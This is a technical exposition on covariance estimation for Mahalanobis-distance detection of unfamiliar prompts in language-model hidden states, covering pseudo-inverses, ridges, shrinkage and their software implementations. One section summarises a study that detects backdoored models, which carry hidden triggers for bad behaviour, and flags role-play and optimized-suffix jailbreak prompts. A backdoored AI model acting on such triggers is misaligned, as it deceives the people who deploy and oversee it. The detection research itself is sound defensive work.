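When n is at most d, S is singular and has no inverse. A common substitute is the pseudo-inverse S⁺, which ignores the null space of S. Pires and Branco (2019) proved in *High dimensionality* that S⁺ gives the same score to every point used to fit S.

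The proof is short. Let X be the n by d matrix whose rows are the deviations from the mean, so S = XᵀX/(n − 1). The scores of the fitting prompts are the diagonal entries of

X S⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) · X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = (n − 1)P.

Here P is the n by n matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Each column sums to zero, because the deviations do. If the prompts are in general position, meaning there are no duplicates or other exact dependencies, X has rank n − 1, and its columns span every vector that sums to zero. The projection onto that space is P = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a vector of n ones, and each of its diagonal entries is 1 − 1/n. Every fitting prompt therefore scores

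(n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n.

The formula does not include the hidden states, so with 200 reference prompts, as in *LPDS*, each of them would score 198.005 whatever it contained. Pires and Branco explain the result geometrically. Whitening turns any three points into an equilateral triangle and any four into a regular tetrahedron, so all points are equally far from the center and from one another.

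A detector with class means has the same problem. A prompt in a class of n_c prompts scores (n − 1)(1 − 1/n_c) against its own class mean. With 60 utterances in twelve classes of five, every utterance scores 47.2. Talur and colleagues attributed poor detection at this sample size to the covariance, not to the encoder's features.

A developer therefore can't use these scores to find odd prompts in the reference set. Outlier detectors designed for many dimensions can fail too. Pires and Branco simulated Gaussian data modeled on a cancer dataset with 40 tumor samples and 2,000 genes, and ran outlier detectors that should have flagged about one sample in 40. One method, ROBPCA, flagged a median of 12. When they kept only five genes, it flagged about as many as expected.

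New prompts don't all get the same score, but their scores can be badly wrong in either direction. If the true covariance is the identity and d = 4,096, the pseudo-inverse gives these averages:

| Reference prompts n | Fitting prompts | New familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 998 | 323 |
| 2,000 | 1,998 | 1,907 |
| 4,000 | 3,998 | about 167,000 |

With the true covariance, both averages would be close to 4,096. Adding prompts can make the detector worse as n rises toward d, because the newest directions have tiny estimated variances and get enormous weights. The same happens as n falls toward d. Maciejewski and colleagues simulated this case once, with two classes of 1,000 points and d = 2,000, and AUROC fell to about 0.5. The local outlier factor, which compares a point's local density with that of its neighbors, stayed above 0.8. It had an advantage, though, because it uses Euclidean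 distance and the simulated variables were uncorrelated with equal variance.

No simple factor corrects the bias of the pseudo-inverse for real data. The exact average of the pseudo-inverse is known when the true covariance is the identity, but not for a general covariance (Imori and von Rosen, 2020, *On the Mean and Dispersion of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse*). Hartlap and colleagues found in simulations that the bias depended strongly on the true covariance, and they advise against using the pseudo-inverse when d is greater than n − 1.

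### Pseudo-inverse against a tiny ridge

To see what else the pseudo-inverse misses, split a new prompt's deviation into two perpendicular parts:

h − μ̂ = s + r

The part s lies in the span of the reference deviations, and r lies in the null space. The pseudo-inverse score is sᵀS⁺s, so r has no effect on it. A prompt that differs from the mean only in directions in which the reference set does not vary therefore scores zero. *Time Series Classification by Class-Specific Mahalanobis Distance Measures* (2010) calls the resulting distance a pseudometric because it can be zero between two different points.

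Adding a small ridge ε to the diagonal of S has the opposite effect. Every eigenvalue rises by ε, including the zeros, and the score becomes

Σᵢ sᵢ²/(λᵢ + ε) + ‖r‖²/ε,

where sᵢ is the component of s along the i-th principal component. As ε shrinks, the last term outgrows the rest, and the score is roughly ‖r‖²/ε. The detector then ranks prompts by how far they lie outside the span and ignores almost everything about their position within it. Reducing ε further makes the scores larger but hardly changes their order. The estimated variances no longer matter, so this is really a Euclidean distance in the null space.

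The null space of the sample covariance can contain most of a familiar prompt's deviation. With 1,000 prompts, d = 4,096 and a true covariance equal to the identity, it contains 76% of the deviation's squared length on average. The share is smaller for real hidden states, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

The two methods can rank the same prompts differently. Suppose prompt A has an unusual combination of familiar features, and prompt B has a feature absent from the reference set:

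| Prompt | sᵀS⁺s | ‖r‖² | Score with pseudo-inverse | Score with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 2 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| B | 600 | 10 | 600 | 10,600 |

The order changes at ε = 1/300 if the ridge is too small to affect the score within the span. For detecting unfamiliar prompts, the tiny ridge seems safer because it at least responds to new directions. But the fitting prompts all have r = 0, so their scores are far too low to represent those of new familiar prompts. Larger ridges, chosen to improve the estimate, are a form of shrinkage and behave differently from both.

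### What the software does

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance*, part of an open-source library of uncertainty measures for language models, adds a ridge to the covariance matrix. It tries increasing powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹ and stops at the first that leaves no negative eigenvalue. It then inverts the matrix in 64-bit precision and returns the square root of the score, which doesn't affect the ranking.

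A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues in exact arithmetic, so any that appear come from rounding. The search therefore stops when the ridge is large enough to offset the rounding error. That error depends on the largest variance and the numerical precision, and very little on how well the reference set determines the covariance. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 10⁻¹⁵ to a variance of 0.25 doesn't change the stored number, so the first several attempts may do nothing.

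The stopping rule also allows an eigenvalue barely above zero, and the corresponding direction can then dominate the score. If every ridge fails, the code uses 10⁻¹ anyway. An absolute ridge also affects layers differently depending on their scale. skfolio, a library for investment portfolios, avoids this by setting its ridge as a fraction of the average variance, although the default fraction is only 10⁻¹².

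Fortuna, another uncertainty library, uses class means and a shared covariance, which it inverts with the pseudo-inverse. According to a comment in its code, the covariance may be singular, and the pseudo-inverse equals the ordinary inverse when it isn't. In practice, the two are equal only if no eigenvalue falls below a numerical cutoff. Fortuna uses the default cutoff in JAX, a numerical computing library, which treats an eigenvalue of a covariance matrix as zero if it is below 10 · d · eps times the largest one, where eps is the relative precision of the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic with d = 4,096, the cutoff is about 0.5% of the largest variance. Many real components could have variances below this, even when the covariance has full rank.

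Extreme dimensions make the cutoff far more damaging. If one dimension has a variance of 128,500, as in the LLaMA2-7B example, every component with a variance below about 630 gets a weight of zero, so the ordinary dimensions would hardly affect the score.

NumPy's pseudo-inverse function has a default cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵. In a covariance computed in 32-bit precision, rounding errors in the null space are much larger than this, so the function keeps those directions and gives them huge weights. The result is then closer to an inverse with a tiny ridge added than to a pseudo-inverse. A developer should therefore set the cutoff explicitly and report it with the results.

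### Four checks

These checks need only familiar prompts. Before running them, the developer should look for infinite or undefined values in the stored hidden states. LM-Polygraph replaces infinite or undefined entries in the covariance with zeros, which hides the error at that stage.

1. Rank. Compute the eigenvalues of S in 64-bit precision and count those above about 10⁻¹² times the largest. If the count is below d, the ordinary inverse is unusable. The count should equal n − 1, or n minus the number of class means, if that is smaller than d. A lower count points to duplicate prompts, constant coordinates or variances too small to distinguish from rounding error.

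2. Condition number. This is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and it shows how strongly the inverse magnifies errors. Sampling alone produces a value of 34 at n = 8,192 and 3.7 at n = 40,960 when d = 4,096 and the true covariance is the identity. A value near 10⁷ leaves almost no correct digits in 32-bit arithmetic. Scaling each coordinate to unit variance first keeps a single extreme dimension from determining the result. A ridge always lowers the condition number, so a low value after adding one isn't evidence of a good estimate.

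3. Fitted against held-out distances. Set aside some familiar prompts, fit the detector to the rest, and compare the average scores of the two groups. For independent Gaussian data with n well above d, the held-out average should be about n/(n − d) times the fitted one. With 50,000 token vectors and d = 4,096, the expected ratio is 1.09. If the measured ratio is 1.8, the covariance is about as accurate as one from 9,200 independent vectors, assuming that correlation between tokens is the cause. Heavy tails or a difference between the two groups can also raise the ratio. If the model was fine-tuned on the reference prompts, the held-out prompts must be new to the model as well. In Maciejewski and colleagues' image classifiers, training and test images differed even in Euclidean distance, which involves no covariance estimate.

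4. Stability under resampling. Split the reference set into random halves by prompt, fit a detector to each, and score the same held-out prompts with both. If the two detectors disagree about which prompts score highest, the ranking depends on the sample. Each half has a larger d/n than the full set, so this test is pessimistic, and dropping a random tenth of the prompts is a gentler version. The bootstrap, which draws n prompts with replacement, is risky here because it repeats some prompts and omits others. With 6,000 prompts it leaves about 3,800 distinct ones, too few for an invertible covariance at d = 4,096. The two covariances can also be compared directly. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for pairs of image classes, using the eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂, which all equal 1 if the matrices are identical. It compares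 the differences with those between matrices simulated from a single covariance, which differ only through sampling error. For two halves of a reference set, a difference well above the simulated ones suggests that the prompts are correlated or heavy-tailed, so the real sample is less informative than n implies.

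## Shrinking the covariance toward a simpler matrix

The pseudo-inverse gives null-space directions no weight, and a tiny ridge gives them nearly all of it. Shrinkage gives them a moderate weight by averaging the sample covariance S with a simpler matrix T, the target:

Σ̂ = (1 − α)S + αT

The weight on the target T is α, a number between 0 and 1. S is correct on average but has large sampling error. T depends on only a few estimated numbers, so its sampling error is small, but its shape is wrong. With a good α, the weighted average of S and T is more accurate than either matrix. It also has an inverse, even when n is below d, as long as α is above zero and T has positive variance in every direction.

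### The weight on each direction

The most common target is T = λ̄I, where I is the identity matrix and λ̄ = tr S/d is the average variance. This target leaves the principal components of S unchanged and turns each variance λᵢ into (1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄. The weight of component i in the Mahalanobis score is then

wᵢ = 1/((1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄).

Take an average variance of 1 and a top component with a variance of 400. The methods give these weights:

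| Direction | Variance in S | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge of 10⁻⁶ | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top component | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 1 |
| A component of average variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Null space | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 |

Shrinkage with α = 0.1 hardly changes the top component's weight, but it lowers the null-space weight from a million to 10. An unfamiliar feature still raises a prompt's score, and the prompt's position along the familiar directions still affects the ranking. At α = 1 every direction has the same weight, and the score is the squared Euclidean distance divided by λ̄.

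Shrinking the covariance toward λ̄I with weight α ranks prompts exactly as adding a ridge of ε = αλ̄/(1 − α) does, because the two resulting matrices differ only by a constant factor. If the average variance λ̄ is 1, α = 0.1 corresponds to a ridge of about 0.11. Common software uses ridges many orders of magnitude smaller because they are meant to prevent numerical failure, whereas shrinkage is meant to reduce estimation error.

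Large ridges have worked on image models. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) standardized each feature to a variance of 1 and tried ridges from zero to infinity, the Euclidean limit. They found that a ridge of 1, equivalent to α = 0.5, worked well for every network and dataset. Their features were the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, so they had far fewer features than a hidden state has coordinates. They compared the ridges by AUROC on test sets, which makes the chosen value look somewhat better than it would on new data.

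Extreme dimensions inflate λ̄. In the LLaMA2-7B example, they raise it to about 42.5. At α = 0.1, the target then adds 4.25 to the variance of every direction, which is 17 times the variance of an ordinary dimension. The developer should remove or rescale these dimensions before shrinking toward λ̄I.

### Choosing α from the error in the covariance

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, choose the α that minimizes the expected squared error of Σ̂. They define the squared size of a matrix A as ‖A‖² = tr(AAᵀ)/d, the sum of its squared entries divided by d. Let τ = tr Σ/d be the average true variance, and take τI as the target for now. The derivation needs only the error of the target and the error of the sample covariance:

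a² = ‖Σ − τI‖² and b² = E‖S − Σ‖²

1. The error of the weighted average is Σ̂ − Σ = (1 − α)(S − Σ) + α(τI − Σ).

2. Its expected squared size is (1 − α)²b² + α²a². The cross term disappears because S equals Σ on average.

3. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives −2(1 − α)b² + 2αa² = 0, so the best weight is α* = b²/(a² + b²).

4. The true Σ is unknown, so both parts of the fraction need estimates. The denominator a² + b² equals E‖S − τI‖², which ‖S − λ̄I‖² estimates. For the numerator, write xⱼ = hⱼ − μ̂ for the deviation of prompt j. S is essentially the average of the n matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ, so the scatter of these matrices around S shows how far S is likely to be from Σ:

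b̂² = (1/n²) Σⱼ ‖xⱼxⱼᵀ − S‖²

The Ledoit–Wolf weight is α̂ = b̂²/‖S − λ̄I‖², or 1 if the ratio exceeds 1. Substituting α* into the expected error shows that shrinkage reduces the squared error of S by a fraction α*, so an α* of 0.05 reduces it by only 5%.

The derivation does not assume Gaussian data. Ledoit and Wolf prove that α̂ approaches the best weight as n and d grow together, if the prompts are independent and their hidden states don't have too many extreme values. In their simulations, the result was a good approximation with about 20 observations and 20 variables.

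How much shrinkage the rule applies depends on how evenly the variance is spread over the components. Let q = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). It equals d if all components have the same variance and approaches 1 if a single component has almost all of it. For Gaussian data, the best weight is nearly

α* ≈ (1 + q)/(1 + q + n(1 − q/d)).

At d = 4,096 this gives:

| Spread of variance q | n = 200 | n = 1,000 | n = 8,192 |
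|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.065 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all true variances are equal, the best shrinkage weight is 1 at any sample size, and Euclidean distance is the right score. If a few components account for most of the variance, as in the middle layers of many language models, the rule shrinks very little, even with only 1,000 prompts for 4,096 dimensions.

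### The Gaussian version

With Gaussian data, a more accurate estimate of α is possible. Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, start from the exact formula for the best Gaussian weight, which contains the unknown tr(Σ) and tr(Σ²). They insert a first guess at Σ, compute α, use it to form a better guess, and repeat. The repetition converges to a closed formula, the oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) weight:

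α_OAS = [(1 − 2/d) tr(S²) + (tr S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)(tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d)]

Again, values above 1 become 1. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, OAS had a smaller error than Ledoit–Wolf at small sample sizes. Their derivation also assumes that the mean is known to be zero. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) extends OAS to data that do not meet this condition.

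The Gaussian assumption matters for hidden states because OAS uses only tr(S) and tr(S²), which contain no information about heavy tails. In the LLaMA2-7B example, if only the first of every 50 tokens has extreme values, OAS gives a weight of about 2/n, while Ledoit–Wolf gives about 47/n. The variance of the extreme dimensions comes from one token in 50, so S is much less accurate than it would be for Gaussian data with the same variances. The Ledoit–Wolf weight reflects this because it depends on the scatter of the xⱼxⱼᵀ.

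Both rules treat the n vectors as independent, so with several tokens from each prompt they overestimate the accuracy of S and give too small an α. The developer can replace n in the OAS formula with the effective sample size for a variance. For Ledoit–Wolf, the developer could average xⱼxⱼᵀ over the tokens of each prompt, then measure the scatter between prompts.

### A separate correction for each eigenvalue

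Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way toward the average. In the example with α = 0.1, a component whose true variance is 0.01 ends up with about 0.109, and its weight falls from 100 to about 9. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, note that linear shrinkage hardly improves on S when d/n is small or the true variances are widely spread. Hidden-state variances are widely spread, so this limitation applies to them.

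Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample components vᵢ but corrects each eigenvalue individually. The value with the smallest squared error is

dᵢ = vᵢᵀΣvᵢ,

the true variance of familiar prompts along the sample component. This usually differs from the true eigenvalue, because the sample component itself points in a slightly wrong direction and mixes several true components. If every true variance is 1, then dᵢ is 1 for every component, even where sampling error produced an eigenvalue of 0.086 or 2.91.

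The developer can't compute dᵢ directly without knowing Σ. When n and d are both large, however, dᵢ is close to

λᵢ / |1 − c − cλᵢ s(λᵢ)|², with c = d/n,

where s is a complex-valued function that depends only on the distribution of the sample eigenvalues. The correction to one eigenvalue therefore depends on where the others lie. In the simulations of Ledoit and Wolf, linear shrinkage rarely had a smaller error than the nonlinear version, and when it did, the difference was very small.

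The 2012 method works only when d is below n. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) extends it to d above n, and *Analytical nonlinear shrinkage of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2020) replaces the numerical procedure with an explicit formula. In the earlier working paper, Ledoit and Wolf (2017) report that the formula is typically 1,000 times faster at the same accuracy and handles up to 10,000 dimensions, which is enough for most hidden states. When d is above n, every null-space direction gets the same corrected variance, because the reference set has no information that distinguishes these directions.

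The theory assumes the true variances stay within fixed limits as d grows. Hidden states with one very large component and thousands of small ones fit this assumption poorly, which is another reason to deal with extreme dimensions first.

### The covariance, its inverse and detection

Ledoit–Wolf and OAS minimize the squared error in the covariance, but a detector uses its inverse. Squared error depends mostly on the largest variances, even though the inverse gives the smallest variances the most weight. The table compares squared error with the loss in Gaussian log-likelihood, which is how much worse the estimated variance predicts new data than the true variance does. For one direction with true variance v and estimated variance v̂, this loss is ½(v/v̂ − 1 − log(v/v̂)).

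| True variance | Estimate | Correct weight | Estimated weight | Squared error | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 440 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 1,600 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.0081 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.000081 | 3.35 |

Squared error and the effect on the detector rank these errors in opposite order. Almost all the squared error comes from a 10% error in the top component, which is harmless to the detector. Estimating a small variance at a tenth of its true value multiplies that component's weight by ten but adds almost nothing to the squared error.

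Ledoit and Wolf raise this problem in their 2012 paper. They call inverting a shrunk covariance "ad hoc" and get much better estimates of the precision matrix by shrinking the inverse eigenvalues directly. Suppose a sample component is an equal mixture of two true components with variances of 1 and 0.01. Its true variance is 0.505, so inverting the corrected covariance gives it a weight of about 2. The direct method instead estimates vᵢᵀΣ⁻¹vᵢ, which is 50.5. It isn't obvious which weight is better for detection. Inverting the corrected covariance makes the component contribute 1 on average to a familiar prompt's score, as it should, but the direct method gives a more accurate precision matrix.

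Even an accurate precision matrix may not give the best detector. *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* makes the same point about classifiers, that a better estimate of Σ⁻¹ does not necessarily improve classification. In finance, the task can define the error to minimize. *Precision versus Shrinkage* (2023) describes one such measure, the true variance of the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. A detector has no equivalent measure unless the developer assumes something about how OOD prompts differ from familiar ones.

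A short calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose familiar hidden states are Gaussian with known variances λᵢ, and OOD prompts have the same covariance but a different mean. Let tᵢ be the squared shift of that mean along component i. A score with weights wᵢ then separates the two groups, in standard deviations of the familiar scores, by

Σᵢ wᵢtᵢ / √(2 Σᵢ wᵢ²λᵢ²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when wᵢ is proportional to tᵢ/λᵢ². The Mahalanobis weights 1/λᵢ are best if the squared shift is proportional to λᵢ, the variance of familiar prompts, so that OOD prompts differ most where familiar prompts vary most. Euclidean distance is best if the squared shift is proportional to λᵢ², which concentrates the shift even more in the top components. If the shift is equally large in every direction, the best weights are 1/λᵢ², which decrease faster with λᵢ than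 the Mahalanobis weights.

Shrinkage lies between the first two cases. Its weights are close to 1/λᵢ for large components and nearly constant for small ones, so they suit OOD prompts that differ little from familiar prompts in the small components. The best α for detection therefore depends on the OOD prompts as well as on sampling error, and a rule that uses only familiar prompts isn't guaranteed to find it.

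### Choosing α by held-out likelihood

Held-out likelihood at least evaluates the inverse. The developer sets aside some familiar prompts, fits μ̂ and S to the rest, and chooses the α that maximizes the average Gaussian log-likelihood of the held-out prompts. Apart from a constant, this is

L(α) = −½ [log det Σ̂ + average of (h − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (h − μ̂)].

The second term is the average held-out Mahalanobis score. It becomes huge when α is too small, because held-out prompts extend into the null space, where the weight is 1/(αλ̄). The determinant term discourages making α too large, since inflating the small variances lowers the scores but raises log det Σ̂. Under the log-likelihood loss, misestimating a variance by a given ratio raises the loss by the same amount whether the variance is large or small.

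Searching for α takes little compute because all values of α share the same principal components, so one decomposition of S is enough for the whole grid. The developer should split by prompt, repeat the procedure over several splits, and check that the chosen α isn't at the end of the grid. A few extreme held-out prompts can dominate the average score and push α up, so it also helps to repeat the search without the most extreme 1%.

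The same search works for targets that have no closed formula. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) uses leave-one-out cross-validation for general targets and reports accuracy close to that of the best possible α. The target could be the covariance of a large background corpus, for example. With far more background texts than hidden-state dimensions, it would have full rank and a realistic shape, although it might differ from the covariance of the familiar prompts.

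Rajasekaran and colleagues state that cross-validation can't determine the ridge in their detector. That is true if the goal is detection accuracy and no OOD examples are available. Cross-validation on held-out likelihood doesn't need OOD examples, but because it doesn't use them, it can't guarantee the best detection. The results on intent data in a later section address whether shrinkage improves AUROC.

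### Keeping only the diagonal

The target can also be diag(S), the diagonal matrix of the coordinates' variances, instead of λ̄I. Shrinking toward it leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by 1 − α. This is the same as dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and then shrinking the correlation matrix toward the identity. An extreme dimension therefore keeps its large variance and doesn't affect the variances of the others.

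Full shrinkage, α = 1, gives the diagonal score:

M_diag(h) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²/sᵢᵢ

Here hᵢ is coordinate i of the hidden state and sᵢᵢ is its sample variance. The score needs only d variances, and it has no null space unless a coordinate is constant. For Gaussian data, each variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 10% with 200 prompts and 4.5% with 1,000, regardless of d.

The diagonal score depends on the choice of coordinate axes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it ranked points A and B in the same order as Euclidean distance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the principal components, and the diagonal score then equals the full Mahalanobis score. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage toward λ̄I gives the same scores in either set of axes. The coordinate axes of a hidden state are not entirely arbitrary, since massive activations stay in fixed coordinates,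 but the axes may not line up with the directions of familiar variation.

Correlations also make the diagonal score noisier. If the hidden states of familiar prompts are Gaussian with correlation matrix R, the score has mean d and variance 2 tr(R²). With d = 4,096 and no correlations, its standard deviation is 91. This rises to 819 if the variance of the standardized coordinates is as concentrated as in the q = 50 case in the earlier table. An OOD shift would then have to add nine times as much to the diagonal score to be equally detectable.

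### When ignoring correlations beats estimating them

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) analyzed this choice for classification between two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. It studied two rules that assign each new point to the class with the nearer mean. One rule measures distance with the full sample covariance, using the pseudo-inverse when d exceeds n, and the other uses only the diagonal.

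As d/n grows without limit, the worst-case error of the full rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing, because the pseudo-inverse uses only about n of the d directions. If the true covariance is the identity, for example, these directions contain about n/d of the squared difference between the class means. With 200 points and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 5%.

The diagonal rule has a limit on its error that does not depend on d/n. Let c be the smallest Mahalanobis distance between the class means, and let K be the largest allowed condition number of the true correlation matrix. If log d is small relative to n, the worst-case error approaches at most

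1 − Φ(c√K/(1 + K)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the covariance known, the error would be 1 − Φ(c/2). For c = 4, the formulas give:

| Condition number K | Best possible error | Worst-case error of the diagonal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 35% |

Ignoring correlations is therefore safer when data are scarce and correlations are moderate. Bickel and Levina mention a leukemia dataset on which the diagonal rule did much better than the full rule. They put K at roughly 30 for that dataset.

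Their counterexample, in which every pair of coordinates has the same correlation ρ, is closer to hidden states. Its correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + (d − 1)ρ, and the rest are 1 − ρ. At d = 4,096, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a condition number K of 456, and as d grows the diagonal rule's worst-case error also approaches 50%. A language model layer in which a few components dominate even after standardization would have a similarly large K. The developer can't estimate K accurately from few prompts, because it depends on the smallest true eigenvalue, which the sample does not determine when n is below d.

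The theorem is also about classification, which compares two estimated means, whereas a detector may have only one. Fan and Fan, responding to this result, showed that errors in the class means can accumulate over many features until even the diagonal rule is no better than guessing. Error in the mean adds only 0.1% to the average score when a single mean is estimated from 1,000 prompts, but 20% when each class mean is estimated from five utterances. The theorem compares the diagonal rule with a full rule that uses the pseudo-inverse, the estimate most in need of improvement, so it doesn't establish that the diagonal is better than a covariance with well-chosen shrinkage.

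### Diagonal scores within layers, shrinkage across them

A recent detector for large language models uses the diagonal where dimensions far outnumber prompts and Ledoit–Wolf where they don't. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor how the last token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next. They use 200 clean prompts as the reference set and compute the score in three steps:

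1. For each layer, they subtract the layer's hidden state from the next layer's. They compute the diagonal score of this difference and take its square root.

2. They standardize each layer's result, so that a prompt has one number per layer, 28 to 48 in total.

3. They apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the covariance of these numbers and compute a Mahalanobis distance from it.

The last step has at least four prompts per dimension, compared with one prompt per 20 dimensions in a hidden state of Llama-3-8B. The covariance across that model's 32 layers has 528 free entries. It captures correlations between layers, so a moderate deviation in an unusual combination of layers can produce a high score. It does not include correlations between coordinates within a layer.

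Min and colleagues tested models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers learned in training that cause bad behavior. The detector missed an average of 0.9% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3-8B it missed 4.2%, or 9.4% including one model that misbehaved even without its trigger. It also flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreak prompts that told the model to play an unrestricted character, and 65.5% to 99% of jailbreaks with machine-optimized suffixes.

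These detection rates came with false alarms on 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests, above the 10% target. One cause may be that the leave-one-out calibration refits only the last step. Each calibration prompt still helps determine the means and standard deviations used in its own layer scores, so it looks slightly more typical than a new prompt would.

The results are for the complete pipeline, so they don't show how much shrinkage contributed or whether a full covariance within each layer would have done better. Min and colleagues say the attacks' clearest anomalies occur in coordinates with low variance on clean prompts, which fits the choice of the diagonal. A score with weights 1/sᵢᵢ emphasizes those coordinates, while strong shrinkage toward λ̄I would suppress them.

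### Between separate and shared class covariances

If the reference set has classes or clusters, the target can be their shared covariance. Each class then gets its own matrix, and small classes borrow most of it from the others. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* treats each class covariance as a random draw around the shared covariance Σ₀. A parameter ν₀ sets how closely the classes resemble one another. Ignoring uncertainty in the class mean, the estimate for a class with n_c examples and sample covariance S_c is

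Σ̂_c = (kΣ₀ + n_cS_c)/(k + n_c), with k = ν₀ − d − 1.

The shared covariance counts as k additional examples. With k = 300, its weight α is 0.75 for a class of 100 examples and 0.25 for a class of 900. As ν₀ grows, all classes approach the same covariance, as in the usual nearest-class score. The method learns ν₀ by maximizing the likelihood of the reference data. It computes the final scores from heavy-tailed Student's t distributions, which allow for remaining uncertainty in the covariance.

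The paper tested the method on image features with d = 512 for the CIFAR datasets and d = 768 for ImageNet. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar images | OOD images | Relative score, shared covariance | Partial pooling, full matrices | Partial pooling, diagonal matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
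| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.926 | 0.863 | 0.909 |

Full covariance matrices helped only on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They did much worse on ImageNet, which has roughly 1,300 per class, even though the amount of pooling was chosen using the likelihood. A single ν₀ applies the same amount of pooling to every direction, which may be too crude in 768 dimensions. The diagonal version learns a separate value for each coordinate. A further version also lets all variances of a class rise or fall together, and it had the best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 0.810.

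In this experiment, the method rotated the features to the principal components of the average within-class covariance before fitting the diagonal matrices. The model therefore kept correlations common to all classes and lost only the class-specific ones. A developer can do the same with clusters of prompts if the pooled covariance is accurate enough to define the axes.

The closest evidence for language models comes from *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, where per-cluster covariances with a ridge did no better than one common whitening. A ridge shrinks each matrix toward the identity. Shrinking it toward the covariance of all safe prompts instead would use more of the data, but the image results give no reason to expect a large gain.

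### Avoiding the d by d matrix

With fewer prompts than dimensions, the shrunk score doesn't require inverting a d by d matrix, or even storing one. Let X be the n by d matrix of reference deviations, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1), and let G = XXᵀ be the n by n matrix of their inner products. For a new prompt, write u = h − μ̂ and g = Xu. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a sum of matrices, then gives

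M(h) = (1/(αλ̄)) · [‖u‖² − gᵀ(G + κI)⁻¹g], with κ = (n − 1)αλ̄/(1 − α).

The score starts from the squared Euclidean distance and subtracts a correction for the directions in which reference prompts vary. The only matrix to invert is n by n. At d = 4,096 and with 64-bit numbers, the costs are approximately:

| | d by d matrix, n = 1,000 | n by n matrix, n = 1,000 | n by n matrix, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
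| Multiplications to form the matrix | 17 billion | 4 billion | 0.16 billion |
| Multiplications to factor it | 23 billion | 0.3 billion | 3 million |
| Memory per layer | 134 MB | 41 MB | 7 MB |
| Multiplications per score | 17 million | 5 million | 0.9 million |

The memory figures for the n by n method include X, which the detector needs for every new prompt. Both methods take little computing time compared with running the model, but the difference in memory grows with the number of layers the detector covers. For 32 layers, the d by d matrices take 4.3 GB, and the n by n method takes 1.3 GB with 1,000 prompts or 0.2 GB with 200. The advantage disappears as n approaches d.

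To compare many values of α, it is better to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G once. If γᵢ is a positive eigenvalue of G with unit eigenvector zᵢ, then S has variance λᵢ = γᵢ/(n − 1) along the component vᵢ = Xᵀzᵢ/√γᵢ. The score is

M(h) = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀu)²/((1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄) + (‖u‖² − Σᵢ (vᵢᵀu)²)/(αλ̄).

Both sums run over the components with positive variance, at most n − 1 of them, and the last term covers the whole null space. Changing α changes only the denominators. The same numbers give the determinant needed for held-out likelihood, because each null-space direction adds log(αλ̄) to log det Σ̂. Nonlinear shrinkage uses the same formula with corrected variances in the denominators. To shrink toward diag(S), the developer first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and then sets λ̄ to 1.

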